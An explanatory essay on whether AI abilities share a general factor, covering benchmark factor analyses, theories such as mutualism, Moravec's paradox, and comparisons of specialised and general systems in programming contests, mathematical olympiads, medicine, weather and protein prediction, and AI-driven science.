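Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark (a standard test for models) as a mental test. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, predicting the next word, and reasoning. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found one dominant component and much smaller ones for reasoning and programming.

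The research group Epoch AI relies on the same regularity for its Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number. Its analysis of the data behind the index, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, again found one large component. Three studies in 2026 repeated this kind of analysis on newer models: *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?*, and a study by Krakauer.

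| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell, Hao and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% (82% for three factors) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
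| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

The percentages come from slightly different methods, so small differences between them mean little. The 33% in the earliest study is less of an exception than it looks, because Burnell, Hao and colleagues used a technique that spreads the variation across several factors and allows those factors to correlate. The correlations between their factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. Most of the other percentages are higher than the 40% to 60% typical of people.

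Zhu's study bears most directly on whether expert work and breadth go together, because four of its twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that require several steps with software tools. Zhu hid each of these four in turn and predicted the models' scores on it from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation. Three separate factors accounted for 81%, but this small advantage disappeared when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods. The eleven always included the other three work benchmarks, so the predictions did not rely on academic tests alone. Still, a language model that is better at professional work is usually better on nearly all the other benchmarks.

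However, all the systems tested were language models. Specialised systems such as Stockfish and AlphaFold were not included, and would have failed almost every test. The results therefore show that abilities occur together in systems trained on a very wide range of material, but they are not evidence that a specialised system cannot do expert work.

Krakauer thinks the general factor has begun to weaken even among language models. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length arrived. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a decline.

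Krakauer also subtracted the general component from the five-benchmark data. Scores on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions were still positively correlated (0.59), while scores on the science questions and school arithmetic were negatively correlated (−0.80). The correlations after subtraction averaged −0.24. This average means very little, because subtracting an evenly weighted general component from five scores forces the remainders to add up to roughly zero, which by itself produces an average of about −0.25. The pairs that stay positively correlated are more informative, and they suggest that difficult reasoning is at least partly separate from more routine skills.

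### Why models' scores rise together

Scale is one reason abilities come together in models. Ruan and colleagues studied families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size. Within each family, the general component rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation, which explained more than 90% of the variation in that component. Extra computation improves both a model's French and its chemistry, so the two scores rise together even if neither skill helps the other.

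Release date has a similar effect, since newer models have better data and training methods as well as more computation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share of the first component fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the share fell from 74.5% to 59.6% by a measure that counts only the variation the benchmarks have in common. Zhu had so few models that the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to a much larger drop. Such adjustments also remove some real progress, because newer models are more capable.

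Models from different companies also learn from much the same text. Anything common on the internet, whether organic chemistry or divorce law, will have been in the training data of nearly all of them. Krakauer adds that developers know the popular benchmarks and try to improve their models' scores on them, which has no real parallel in the testing of people.

A factor remains after these adjustments, but it need not be a single ability inside each model. van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, compare three explanations of g in people:

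- **A common cause.** One underlying quantity affects every score, as the temperature of a room affects every thermometer in it.
- **Sampling.** Every test draws on several small processes, and any two tests share some of them. Benchmarks for law and physics both require a model to read the question properly, for example.
- **Mutualism.** Abilities help one another to grow, as a larger vocabulary helps a child to reason and better reasoning helps the child to learn words.

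In the mutualism model, each ability grows towards its own limit and gets a boost from the others. With two abilities, growth stops when

final level = own limit + influence × final level of the other ability

Suppose the influence is 0.2 in both directions. A child whose limits for vocabulary and reasoning are both 10 ends up at 12.5 in each. Another child, with limits of 14 for vocabulary and 10 for reasoning, ends up at about 16.7 and 13.3. The second child reasons better only because of a larger vocabulary. Across many such children the two scores will correlate, even if the limits are unrelated and there is no general ability.

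If abilities all influence each other equally, the mutualism model predicts exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings, so no number of test scores of this kind could show which model is true. The difference matters for AI because getting better at science would make a system better at other things only if mutualism is true.

Epoch AI asks a similar question by contrasting two worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so developers can only improve everything at once. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers pay for the work on each ability.

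The second component in Epoch AI's data is weak evidence for the contingent world. It separates models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer from models that are good at vision and mathematics. The models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. But the component was only borderline significant, and a company's priorities could produce it even if most abilities spread from one task to another.

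In a deep world, any laboratory that built an HLCAI would get most of an AGI along with it. In a contingent world, it could build a model that is superb at mathematics and add the other abilities later, or never. The real world is probably somewhere in between, and to find out where, researchers need to train models on one kind of task and test them on another.

### People and models on one scale

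The general factor among models also stops fitting the scores when people take the same tests. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, added nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, to an index like Epoch AI's. Most people solve the abstract visual puzzles of ARC-AGI almost perfectly but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both tests.

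The lab therefore replaced the single scale with four, one each for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks on a computer, and older question-and-answer tests. At the end of August 2026, the best models were ahead of every human group on science. On one chemistry test, the best model scored 81% and human experts scored 43%. The lab cautions that these tests mostly reward broad knowledge of a field, while a real chemist knows one part of it very well. On the puzzles, the best models were probably ahead of average adults but behind the experts.

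The positions are rough because only 6% of the possible scores were available. In four of the ten runs of the analysis, the best models ranked below average adults on the puzzles. The gap may also be closing quickly, since GPT-6 Astra got a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with its adapter.

The difference in profile matters more than the exact ranking. A person who beat every expert on a graduate science exam could almost certainly do the puzzles too, so employers and universities can reasonably treat success at science as a sign of broad ability. That inference was unsafe for the models of 2026, even though abilities correlate more strongly among models than among people.

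### The order in which abilities appear

Evolution and childhood both suggest that perception and movement come before abstract thinking. In *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021) write that brains have been adapting to perception and movement for many millions of years, while abstract thinking is probably less than 100,000 years old. Tying a shoelace involves many millions of signals between the brain and the muscles, joints, eyes and balance organs, and it feels easy only because the brain is so good at it. Children can recognise faces and pick up toys years before they can do algebra.

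Computers developed differently, as the roboticist Hans Moravec observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Arvind Narayanan's article *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes him as saying that computers could fairly easily reach "adult level performance on intelligence tests or playing checkers", but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was "difficult or impossible". This contrast is now known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec expected work on robots' senses and movement to cover more than half the distance to fully intelligent machines, and work on reasoning to cover the rest.

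Rodney Brooks, who doubted that intelligence needs an internal model of the world, went further. Brooks's argument in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) ran roughly as follows:

1. Evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could move around, sense their surroundings and stay alive.
2. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and expert knowledge is more recent still.
3. Reasoning and expertise must therefore be fairly simple once a creature can cope with the physical world.
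4. Engineers should start with complete but simple robots that work in the real world, and add abilities in layers. A robot might first learn to avoid obstacles, then to wander, then to explore.

On this plan, something like the rat-like robot would come before HLCAI, and expert reasoning would be one of the last steps towards AGI.

The third step is the weak one. Evolution had to begin with survival, because an animal that couldn't find food would have left no descendants, whatever else it could do. Engineers can supply a computer with power, so they don't have to build survival skills first. The time evolution spent on an ability is also a doubtful measure of how hard that ability is to build. Narayanan, in the Normal Tech article, calls the evolutionary explanation of Moravec's paradox "highly dubious" and argues that nobody has properly tested the paradox itself. One problem with testing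 it is that people mostly discuss the tasks that fit. Adding two small numbers is easy for people and computers, and forecasting the weather on a particular day next year is beyond both, but nobody cites either as evidence about the paradox.

Machines have largely developed in the opposite order, with reasoning before perception. They beat the world chess champion long before they could reliably recognise a cat, and language models became good at mathematics while still poor at visual tasks that most people find easy. This refutes the idea that a machine has to master perception and movement before it can reason. A defender of Brooks could answer that language models learned from text full of what people with bodies saw and touched. That may be true, but it means that a machine can reason without first mastering perception and movement itself, as long as it can learn from people who have.

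Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, predicted the reversed order. According to Eleni Angelou's *A Guide to Forecasting AI Science Capabilities*, written for the AI Safety Camp team in 2023, he expected AIs to publish correct science before they could load dishwashers. The Navier–Stokes proof fulfills the first half of the prediction if mathematics counts as science.

The second half depends on what counts as loading a dishwasher. In September 2025, a year before the Navier–Stokes proof, the robotics company Figure released a video of its humanoid robot loading one. But a demonstration in a prepared kitchen is much easier than doing the job in any home. When Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried the home robot NEO in October 2025, a person was controlling it remotely, and it took about five minutes to put three items in the dishwasher. If the robot must work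 on its own in an unfamiliar kitchen, Leahy was probably right, unless home robots improved enormously over the following year.

Leahy also predicted that the world would end before more than 10% of cars drove themselves, and it is too early to tell whether he was right. But driving shows that machines can do some physical tasks well. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers through busy streets in several American cities, although they still have trouble with surprises such as roadworks and emergency scenes.

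Even a clear win for Leahy would not show that HLCAI comes before AGI. Most definitions of AGI leave out physical tasks, so a machine could match people at every kind of mental work and count as an AGI without being able to pick up a plate.

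## Controlled comparisons of specialised and general systems

To test whether a specialist has an advantage over a broader system, researchers give both the same task, or train a model in one field and test it in others. Correlations between test scores don't show this. Goldfeder and colleagues predict that specialists will win when resources are equal. The general system in these experiments is usually a general-purpose language model that falls short of most definitions of AGI. If it wins, that shows that breadth doesn't prevent expert work, but not that expert work requires AGI.

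### Programming contests

In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI compared three of its systems on writing programs that must pass hidden tests within time and memory limits. The first, o1, was a general model that works through a problem at length before answering. The second, o1-ioi, was o1 with extra training on hard programming problems and a hand-built strategy for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. The third, o3, was a later general model with much more training and no hand-built strategy.

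The strategy for o1-ioi had four steps:

1. Split each problem into the subtasks that earn points, and generate 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. Have the model write test inputs, and group together the programs that give the same outputs on all of them.
3. Rank the groups using a learned score, with penalties for programs that fail tests.
4. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, the most that human contestants may submit, starting with the hardest subtasks.

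OpenAI first simulated recent contests from the website Codeforces, which rates programmers much as chess federations rate players.

| System | Rating | Percentile among human competitors |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1 with extra programming training | 1807 | 93rd |
| The same, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with its full strategy | 2214 | 98th |
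| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

Specialising o1 raised its score by 541 points, and more than half of that gain came from simply discarding programs that failed the public tests. The next general model scored 510 points higher than the specialised o1.

At the IOI itself, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Submitting 50 of its programs per problem at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection strategy added 57 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the model would have scored 362, just enough for a gold medal. Its output therefore already included programs good enough for gold, but the selection strategy did not reliably pick them. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems with the 50-submission limit, and it scored about 396. During training, o3 had learned part of the hand-built strategy. When an answer was hard to check, it often wrote a second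 program that was slow but simple, and compared the results.

This comparison is a fair test of what specialisation did for o1, but o3 had far more computation behind it, so it is a poor test of specialists against generalists. OpenAI also ran o3 after the contest, using a version with newer training data, although it checked that the problems were not in that data. The comparison does not include o3 with the hand-built strategy, which might have done better still. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports a gold-medal score at the 2025 contest from gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, using a similar method of generating, grouping and ranking programs. Hand-built strategies were evidently still useful, at least for models below the very best.

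### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets school students six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. Google DeepMind attempted it with specialised systems in 2024 and with a version of its general model Gemini in 2025.

| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | Gemini Deep Think (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
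| Score out of 42 | 28, one point below gold | 35, gold |
| Form of the problems | Translated by people into a formal language | The official text |
| Time taken | From under a minute to three days per problem | Within the students' time limit |

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, the algorithm that had taught itself chess and Go. AlphaProof practised on millions of problems and learned from each proof that passed the check. During the contest, it kept training on variations of the contest problems it had generated. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system could solve the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics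 of counting and arrangement.

A general model from OpenAI also solved five problems in 2025. It had no internet access or other tools, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). OpenAI had not officially entered, and GDN Online reports that three former IMO medallists graded its answers.

The results do not establish that the generalists had overtaken the specialists, because too much else had changed. The 2025 problems were different and may have suited machines better or worse. The companies also had another year to improve their models, and nobody ensured that the systems used the same amount of computation.

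The systems also combined general and specialised elements. According to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), Google DeepMind gave this version of Gemini extra training on theorem proving, a collection of good solutions and tips for IMO problems. Publicly available general models did much worse. Gizmodo reports that none of those tested scored more than 13 points, while a bronze medal required 19. The specialised system, AlphaProof, was built on a broader pre-trained language model.

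Specialised systems that attempted the 2025 problems make a better comparison. ByteDance's system, described in *Seed-Prover* (2025), also writes proofs in Lean, and it proved five of the six. Two of them needed its most compute-intensive setting, which starts from about 5,000 guesses about the problem, tries to prove or disprove each one, and runs for days. Its separate geometry program solved the geometry problem in two seconds. *Aristotle* (2025) describes another Lean system that reached gold-medal level. The specialised systems could therefore solve about as much as the best general ones, although Gemini finished within the students' time limit and ByteDance's system did not.

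The contest no longer separates specialised systems from general ones. In July 2026 the investor Deedy Das gave that year's problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot and to a system from the mathematics start-up Axiom Math. GMA's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that, according to Das, all four got full marks.

### Holding the model fixed

Using the same language model with different software around it removes some of these complications. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) did this for proofs in Lean. The program, also called h1, lets a model edit a proof, read the errors, look up known results and keep trying until the proof passes or the money runs out. It gives the model no plan for breaking up the problem, unlike rival systems such as Goedel-Architect, which maps out the intermediate results and assigns separate agents to prove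 them.

Using the same model, h1 solved 598 of 672 problems from a university mathematics competition at an estimated cost of $1.08 per problem, and Goedel-Architect solved 597 at $1.47. Specialised systems did slightly better on other problems. On 23 theorems at the level of a doctoral exam, the specialised system MerLean proved ten and h1 proved nine with the same version of Claude, though MerLean cost more than twice as much per theorem proved. When Moalla and colleagues gave h1 the next version of Claude, it proved 13. Only a system that includes AlphaProof solved one of the open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and all 16 of h1's attempts at that problem ran out of time.

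Moalla and colleagues also compared h1 with AlphaProof's published result on 100 research conjectures that mathematicians had already settled. AlphaProof had solved 50. A cheap general model in h1 matched that for less than about 30 cents per problem, and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78. Dates again complicate the comparison, because the general models are newer and some may have seen the solutions in training. The researchers were also testing their own program, although they tried to match models and costs where they could.

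General models may have a larger advantage in research than in contests. ByteDance's later paper, *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), explains that contest organisers choose problems that can be solved without knowledge of research papers, while progress in mathematics usually means combining ideas from many papers. A model trained on a wide range of text should be better at combining those ideas than a system trained mostly on proofs.

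### Whether mathematics improves other abilities

The Olympiad results leave open whether a model that gets better at mathematics also gets better at anything else. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of one general-purpose model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics questions using two methods:

- **Imitation** (supervised fine-tuning). A larger model wrote out solutions, the researchers kept the ones with correct answers, and Qwen learned to reproduce them.
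- **Trial and error** (reinforcement learning). Qwen wrote its own solutions and got a reward when the final answer was right.

They then tested the models on mathematics, on other reasoning (science questions, programming, planning and medical exams), and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions in a conversation. The table gives average scores out of 100.

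| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| After trial and error | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.)

Training by imitation and training by trial and error both made the model much better at mathematics, but imitation badly damaged its other abilities. Its score for following instructions fell from 69 to 42 after imitation, but was 70 after trial and error. In programming, imitation lowered its score from 30 to 22, while trial and error raised it to 41.

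One planning test inflates the average gains in other reasoning. Scores on it rose from 11 to over 65 with either method, perhaps partly because the untrained model did not give its answers in the expected form. Without that test, only trial and error shows much transfer, raising the average from 36.6 to 46.2, compared with 37.5 after imitation.

Huan and colleagues examined the models' internal workings to find the reason. Imitation trains a model to copy another model's wording, including habits that have nothing to do with mathematics. Trial and error strengthens behaviour the model already shows some of the time, so less has to change. Trial and error mainly affected words that organise an argument, such as "but" and "so", and it altered the model's internal representation of mathematics questions less than half as much as imitation did. The researchers saw the same pattern in more than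 20 models from other developers, although those models also differed in size and training data.

Goldfeder and colleagues treat negative transfer as a reason to specialise, but in this experiment, training on the same mathematics questions could harm a model's other abilities or improve them, depending on the method. The result of training by trial and error looks more like mutualism, in which abilities help one another to grow. However, Qwen had already learned from an enormous range of text before this training, so the experiment can't show that a machine which knew only mathematics would acquire other abilities by getting better at it. It does suggest that a laboratory could turn a broad model into an expert without making it narrow.

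### Whether medical training makes a better medical model

Medicine allows the reverse experiment, because developers often train a general-purpose model further on medical text and report that it has improved. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) compared ten such language models, each with the exact model it was adapted from. They chose the best prompt for each model separately and checked whether each difference could be due to chance.

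The medical models lost most of their advantage over their general counterparts. On questions about patients' clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models did better in 26.7% of comparisons, tied in 16.7% and did worse in 56.7%. When the researchers also trained both models of each pair on the test tasks, the medical models gained an average of 1.6 percentage points on questions of medical knowledge and showed no reliable improvement on clinical notes.

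Jeong and colleagues blame earlier optimism on unfair comparisons. Some developers compared their model only with models of a different size or design. Others used one prompt for every model, although a prompt that works well for one may work poorly for another. The general models had also probably been trained on much of the same medical literature.

Newer medical models have done somewhat better. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on medical tasks and ranked them by a weighted average of how often each beat the others. Google's MedGemma beat Gemma, the general model it came from, by 0.378 to 0.321 in a small version and by 0.502 to 0.461 in a larger one. But *Medmarks* used one prompt for each test, the practice Jeong and colleagues had criticised. General models still had the best scores on the main set of tests, led by Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 0.663.

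The benefit of specialisation seems to shrink as models grow. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) found that the small MedGemma diagnosed patients better than the small Gemma in most specialties. The larger MedGemma had no advantage in kidney medicine, neurology or radiology. A bigger general model presumably retains more of the medicine in its training data.

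Much of what medical training adds to a model may be better recall. *MedMeta* (2026) tested whether models could draw the right conclusions from a group of medical studies. It found that the medically trained MedGemma did better than Gemma when both relied on memory, but not significantly better when both could read the relevant material. A good search system might therefore be a better investment for a hospital than a specialised model.

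Specialised training can make a model worse at the subject it was trained on. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, found that a general Llama model understood medical jargon better than a version with extra medical training. They closed the gap by reducing the influence of certain components in the medical model, so the model apparently still had the knowledge but something was interfering with it.

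Small specialised models are still attractive where money or computing power is short. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), German medical training made a small model about three and a half times as likely to beat a general model more than three times its size. The training also made the models wordier and caused them to mix languages.

In medicine, as in programming, specialisation often improves a given model a little, but the next good general model may do as well or better. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports gains of about 17% and 20% for two medical models over the models they were built from, but Qwen3-8B, a small general model with no medical tuning, had the best average score in the same comparison. Most of this evidence comes from written questions, so it gives little indication of which model would be safer with real patients.

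### Where specialists keep their advantage

General language models are much less likely to displace specialised systems in weather forecasting or protein structure prediction. Google DeepMind's forecasting model GraphCast takes two snapshots of the world's atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the next one. Each snapshot records 227 quantities, such as temperature and wind speed, at about a million points on the globe, which makes about 235 million numbers. A language model writing out such a forecast as text would reach its length limit long before it finished the first snapshot.

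GraphCast's developers reported in 2023 that it was more accurate than the leading physics-based weather simulation on about 90% of 1,380 measures. AlphaFold similarly became known for outperforming other programs at predicting protein structures. Both comparisons were between specialised systems, so they are not direct evidence that a general model would do worse. However, a system trained mainly on text has no obvious way to match the accuracy of GraphCast or AlphaFold without help.

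The two tasks have several things in common:

- **The data are numerical, and there are a lot of them.** Decades of weather records do for forecasting what the structures already known from experiments did for AlphaFold.
- **The input and output always have the same form.** Engineers can therefore design the whole system around a grid of measurements or a chain of amino acids.
- **The score is clear.** The weather arrives a few days later, and a predicted structure either matches the measured one or does not.

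A clear score can't be the whole explanation, because programming contests have one too and general models excel at them. The more important difference may be how much of the relevant knowledge people have written down. Programming problems are stated in words, and textbooks and websites explain most of the ideas needed to solve them. Nobody has explained in words how to work out a protein's shape from its sequence of, say, 300 amino acids, so training on internet text gives a model little help with that problem.

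Olympiad geometry is an intermediate case. People have written a great deal about it, but a program can also express its diagrams in a small formal language and generate as many practice problems as needed. ByteDance's geometry program collected 230 million of them in about a week. General models can now also solve such problems, so the specialised program's remaining advantage is probably speed.

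### General models that use specialised tools

A general model that can use a specialised model doesn't have to outperform it. Suppose a farmer asks a general model whether to harvest on Thursday or wait until Monday. The model runs the weather model GraphCast, reads the forecast, takes into account that the farmer has hired a machine only until Friday, and recommends Thursday. The general model could only guess at the weather without GraphCast, whose output of 235 million numbers would not by itself tell the farmer when to harvest.

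The experiments with h1 show how hard it is to divide the credit between a model and its tools. With Gemini 3 Flash, h1 solved 69 of 100 competition problems. Without its tools for searching the library of known results, testing fragments of proof and inspecting definitions, it solved 49, or 20 fewer. Removing the model would lose all 69 solutions, because a search tool can't write a proof. The two losses add up to 89, which is more than the system solved.

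The standard way round this in game theory is the Shapley value, which averages what each part adds over every possible order of assembly. The model adds 49 if it comes first and 69 if the tools are already there, an average of 59. The tools add nothing if they come first and 20 if they come second, an average of 10. The shares now add up to 69, most of it from the model.

Even this answer depends on the software around the model. In another simple program, AxProverBase, the same Gemini model solved only 18 of the 100 problems with the same budget. AxProverBase makes the model write a complete new proof after each round of errors, while h1 lets it correct the old one. A poor connection between a model and its tools can evidently waste most of the model's ability, so testing them together may badly underestimate the model.

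It may be more useful to ask whether something simpler could replace each part. Moalla and colleagues found that any one of h1's search tools, or the tool for testing fragments, recovered most of the lost solutions, so no particular tool was essential. In the farmer's case, by contrast, the weather expertise is all in GraphCast. A few lines of ordinary code could fetch the forecast, so only the advice is evidence of the language model's ability. A general model that calls AlphaFold and reports the structure has likewise shown no expertise in protein structure. It would show more if it also did the biologist's part of the work, such as working out why the predicted shape contradicts an earlier experiment.

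## Scientific AI in use

Well before language models existed, machines were choosing what to test in biology and interpreting the results, though only in very narrow areas. AlphaFold later influenced biology far more than these machines did, although it did less of a biologist's work.

### From Adam to AlphaFold

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) starts with DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s and 1970s that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. It reached expert level in this one area by combining a store of chemical knowledge with a search through possible structures. A later program, BACON, rediscovered scientific laws by looking for patterns in numbers, such as two quantities whose product is constant. Both programs relied on people for their data.

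King and colleagues built Adam in the 2000s as a robot laboratory to find out what yeast genes do. Adam could collect its own data, and it stored biological knowledge and competing hypotheses as statements in logic. It chose an experiment that would distinguish between the hypotheses, carried it out, and updated the probability of each hypothesis based on the result.

Suppose biologists know that yeast makes a certain enzyme but not which gene is responsible. Adam considers genes A, B and C, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. It takes a strain that lacks gene A and tries to grow it without the nutrient that the enzyme produces. If A is the right gene, the strain should fail to grow in 90% of trials, and otherwise in only 10%. The strain fails, so the probability of A rises to

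0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

B falls to 6% and C to 4%, and Adam can plan its next experiment around those figures.

King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. He led the project and is not a neutral judge, but Adam's cycle matches the definition of HLCAI. Adam lacked breadth. People chose the kind of question it would investigate and supplied the logic, the robot and the yeast. Its successor, Eve, searched for drugs, using each round of results to choose which compounds to test next. King regards Eve as the ancestor of today's "self-driving" laboratories, which choose and run experiments within a fixed area.

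King also explains why such narrow systems could do science. A scientific problem has a limited context, so a program that studies yeast doesn't need information about politics or vegetables. "AI-complete" tasks are nearly the opposite, since they might require any fact at any moment. Scientists also don't face an opponent who tries to deceive them, as people in business or war do. King's argument seems right for a problem that someone has already defined, but defining one takes wider knowledge, and King still rates people above machines at judging which questions are important.

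AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, has never chosen an experiment. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes how its design changed from a first version that relied mainly on convolutional networks, a technique best known from image recognition. AlphaFold 2, published in 2021, relates distant parts of a protein using attention, the mechanism that language models use to relate distant words. It compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins in other organisms. Two positions that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one has to make up for a change at the other.

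AlphaFold's public database now covers more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. This made the program broader, but it still predicts only how atoms are arranged.

Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. AGI researchers polled in 2009 had given even odds that a machine would do Nobel-quality research by 2045. AlphaFold reached that milestone two decades early only if the program, rather than its makers, did the research. King would credit the makers, arguing that "prediction alone is not scientific autonomy". People choose the problem a predictor works on, the form of its inputs and outputs, its training data and its measure of success.

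### Language models as scientists

Language models can take on more of those choices. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) divides research into six stages: reviewing the literature, generating ideas, preparing an experiment, running it, writing up the findings and producing a finished paper. The systems of 2022 and 2023 mostly handled single stages. One of the more ambitious was Coscientist, which connected a language model to liquid-handling robots and carried out chemical syntheses. In 2024 a system called The AI Scientist produced complete papers about machine learning with very little human help. Of the more than fifty systems in the survey, most were good at only two or three stages.

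Tie and colleagues treat general AI scientists separately from those built for chemistry and materials, biology and medicine, physics and engineering, or social science. But these two groups differ much less than a language model and AlphaFold do. ChemCrow, for example, is a language model connected to chemists' software. Without the software it would be worse at chemistry, but it could still answer questions on unrelated subjects, such as the terms of a divorce settlement. Tie and colleagues also found that systems for different fields had converged on similar designs for each stage. A domain-specific AI scientist of this type is usually a broad model applied to one field, so it isn't evidence that expert science is possible without breadth.

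*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a more recent system in detail. Two scientists at Purdue University set groups of ordinary coding agents to work on research, with one standing instruction to make real, correct and useful progress and not to stop. An agent here is a language model that uses tools repeatedly until it finishes a task.

| Step | What the agents do | What people supply |
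|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Read the literature and decide which ideas to pursue | A short statement of scope, from one topic to a whole field, and access to papers |
| Experiment | Run calculations or attempt proofs | Computing tools; people would also have to run any laboratory experiment |
| Analysis | A fresh agent reviews every result, with a proof or calculation as a check where possible | A review of part of the output |
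| Paper | Write research notes and paper-length drafts | Instructions for writing, and a decision about what to trust |

The researchers supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. They had also proposed laboratory experiments in a sixth area, but nobody had tried them. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they estimated that a full review would take them months. They had chosen areas where a calculation or a proof can expose a mistake. They think much of the work is incremental, like the work most scientists do for most of their careers.

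King warns that writing a research paper does not necessarily make a language model an AI scientist. It must also interpret results and revise its hypotheses, though its experiments may be computational. By that definition, the Purdue agents can reasonably be called AI scientists. Their research was far broader than Adam's, but unlike Adam, they did no laboratory experiments.

Some current work combines broad and narrow systems. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how Claude designed small proteins that stick to a chosen target, as a drug might. Claude ran open-source programs that design proteins and predict their structures, using up to $10,000 of computing per target. An internal, general-purpose research model then rewrote more than 30 such programs in just under four weeks, making them about four times as fast on average. The specialised programs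 had to exist before Claude could use them, and a general model then improved them, with no AGI involved in either step.

### The mathematical results of 2026

In mathematics, the broad models did the expert work themselves. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about this question. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that, according to OpenAI, the proof came from a new general-purpose reasoning model rather than a system trained specifically for mathematics or designed to search through proof strategies.

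Bigger results followed, and the companies were not always so clear about what sort of model had produced them.

| Result in 2026 | How the developer describes the model | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős's unit-distance problem (May) | General-purpose reasoning model | Tried it on a collection of Erdős's problems |
| Zeros of the Riemann zeta function (August) | Unreleased research version of Claude | Asked it to attempt the Riemann hypothesis |
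| Ten problems in mathematics and computer science (August) | Internal version of Astra | Prepared the manuscripts with the same model |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | Internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" | Redirected the agents and passed ideas between groups |
| 722 manuscripts (October) | Internal frontier model | Mostly wrote a single prompt |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Claude | A mathematician guided the search |
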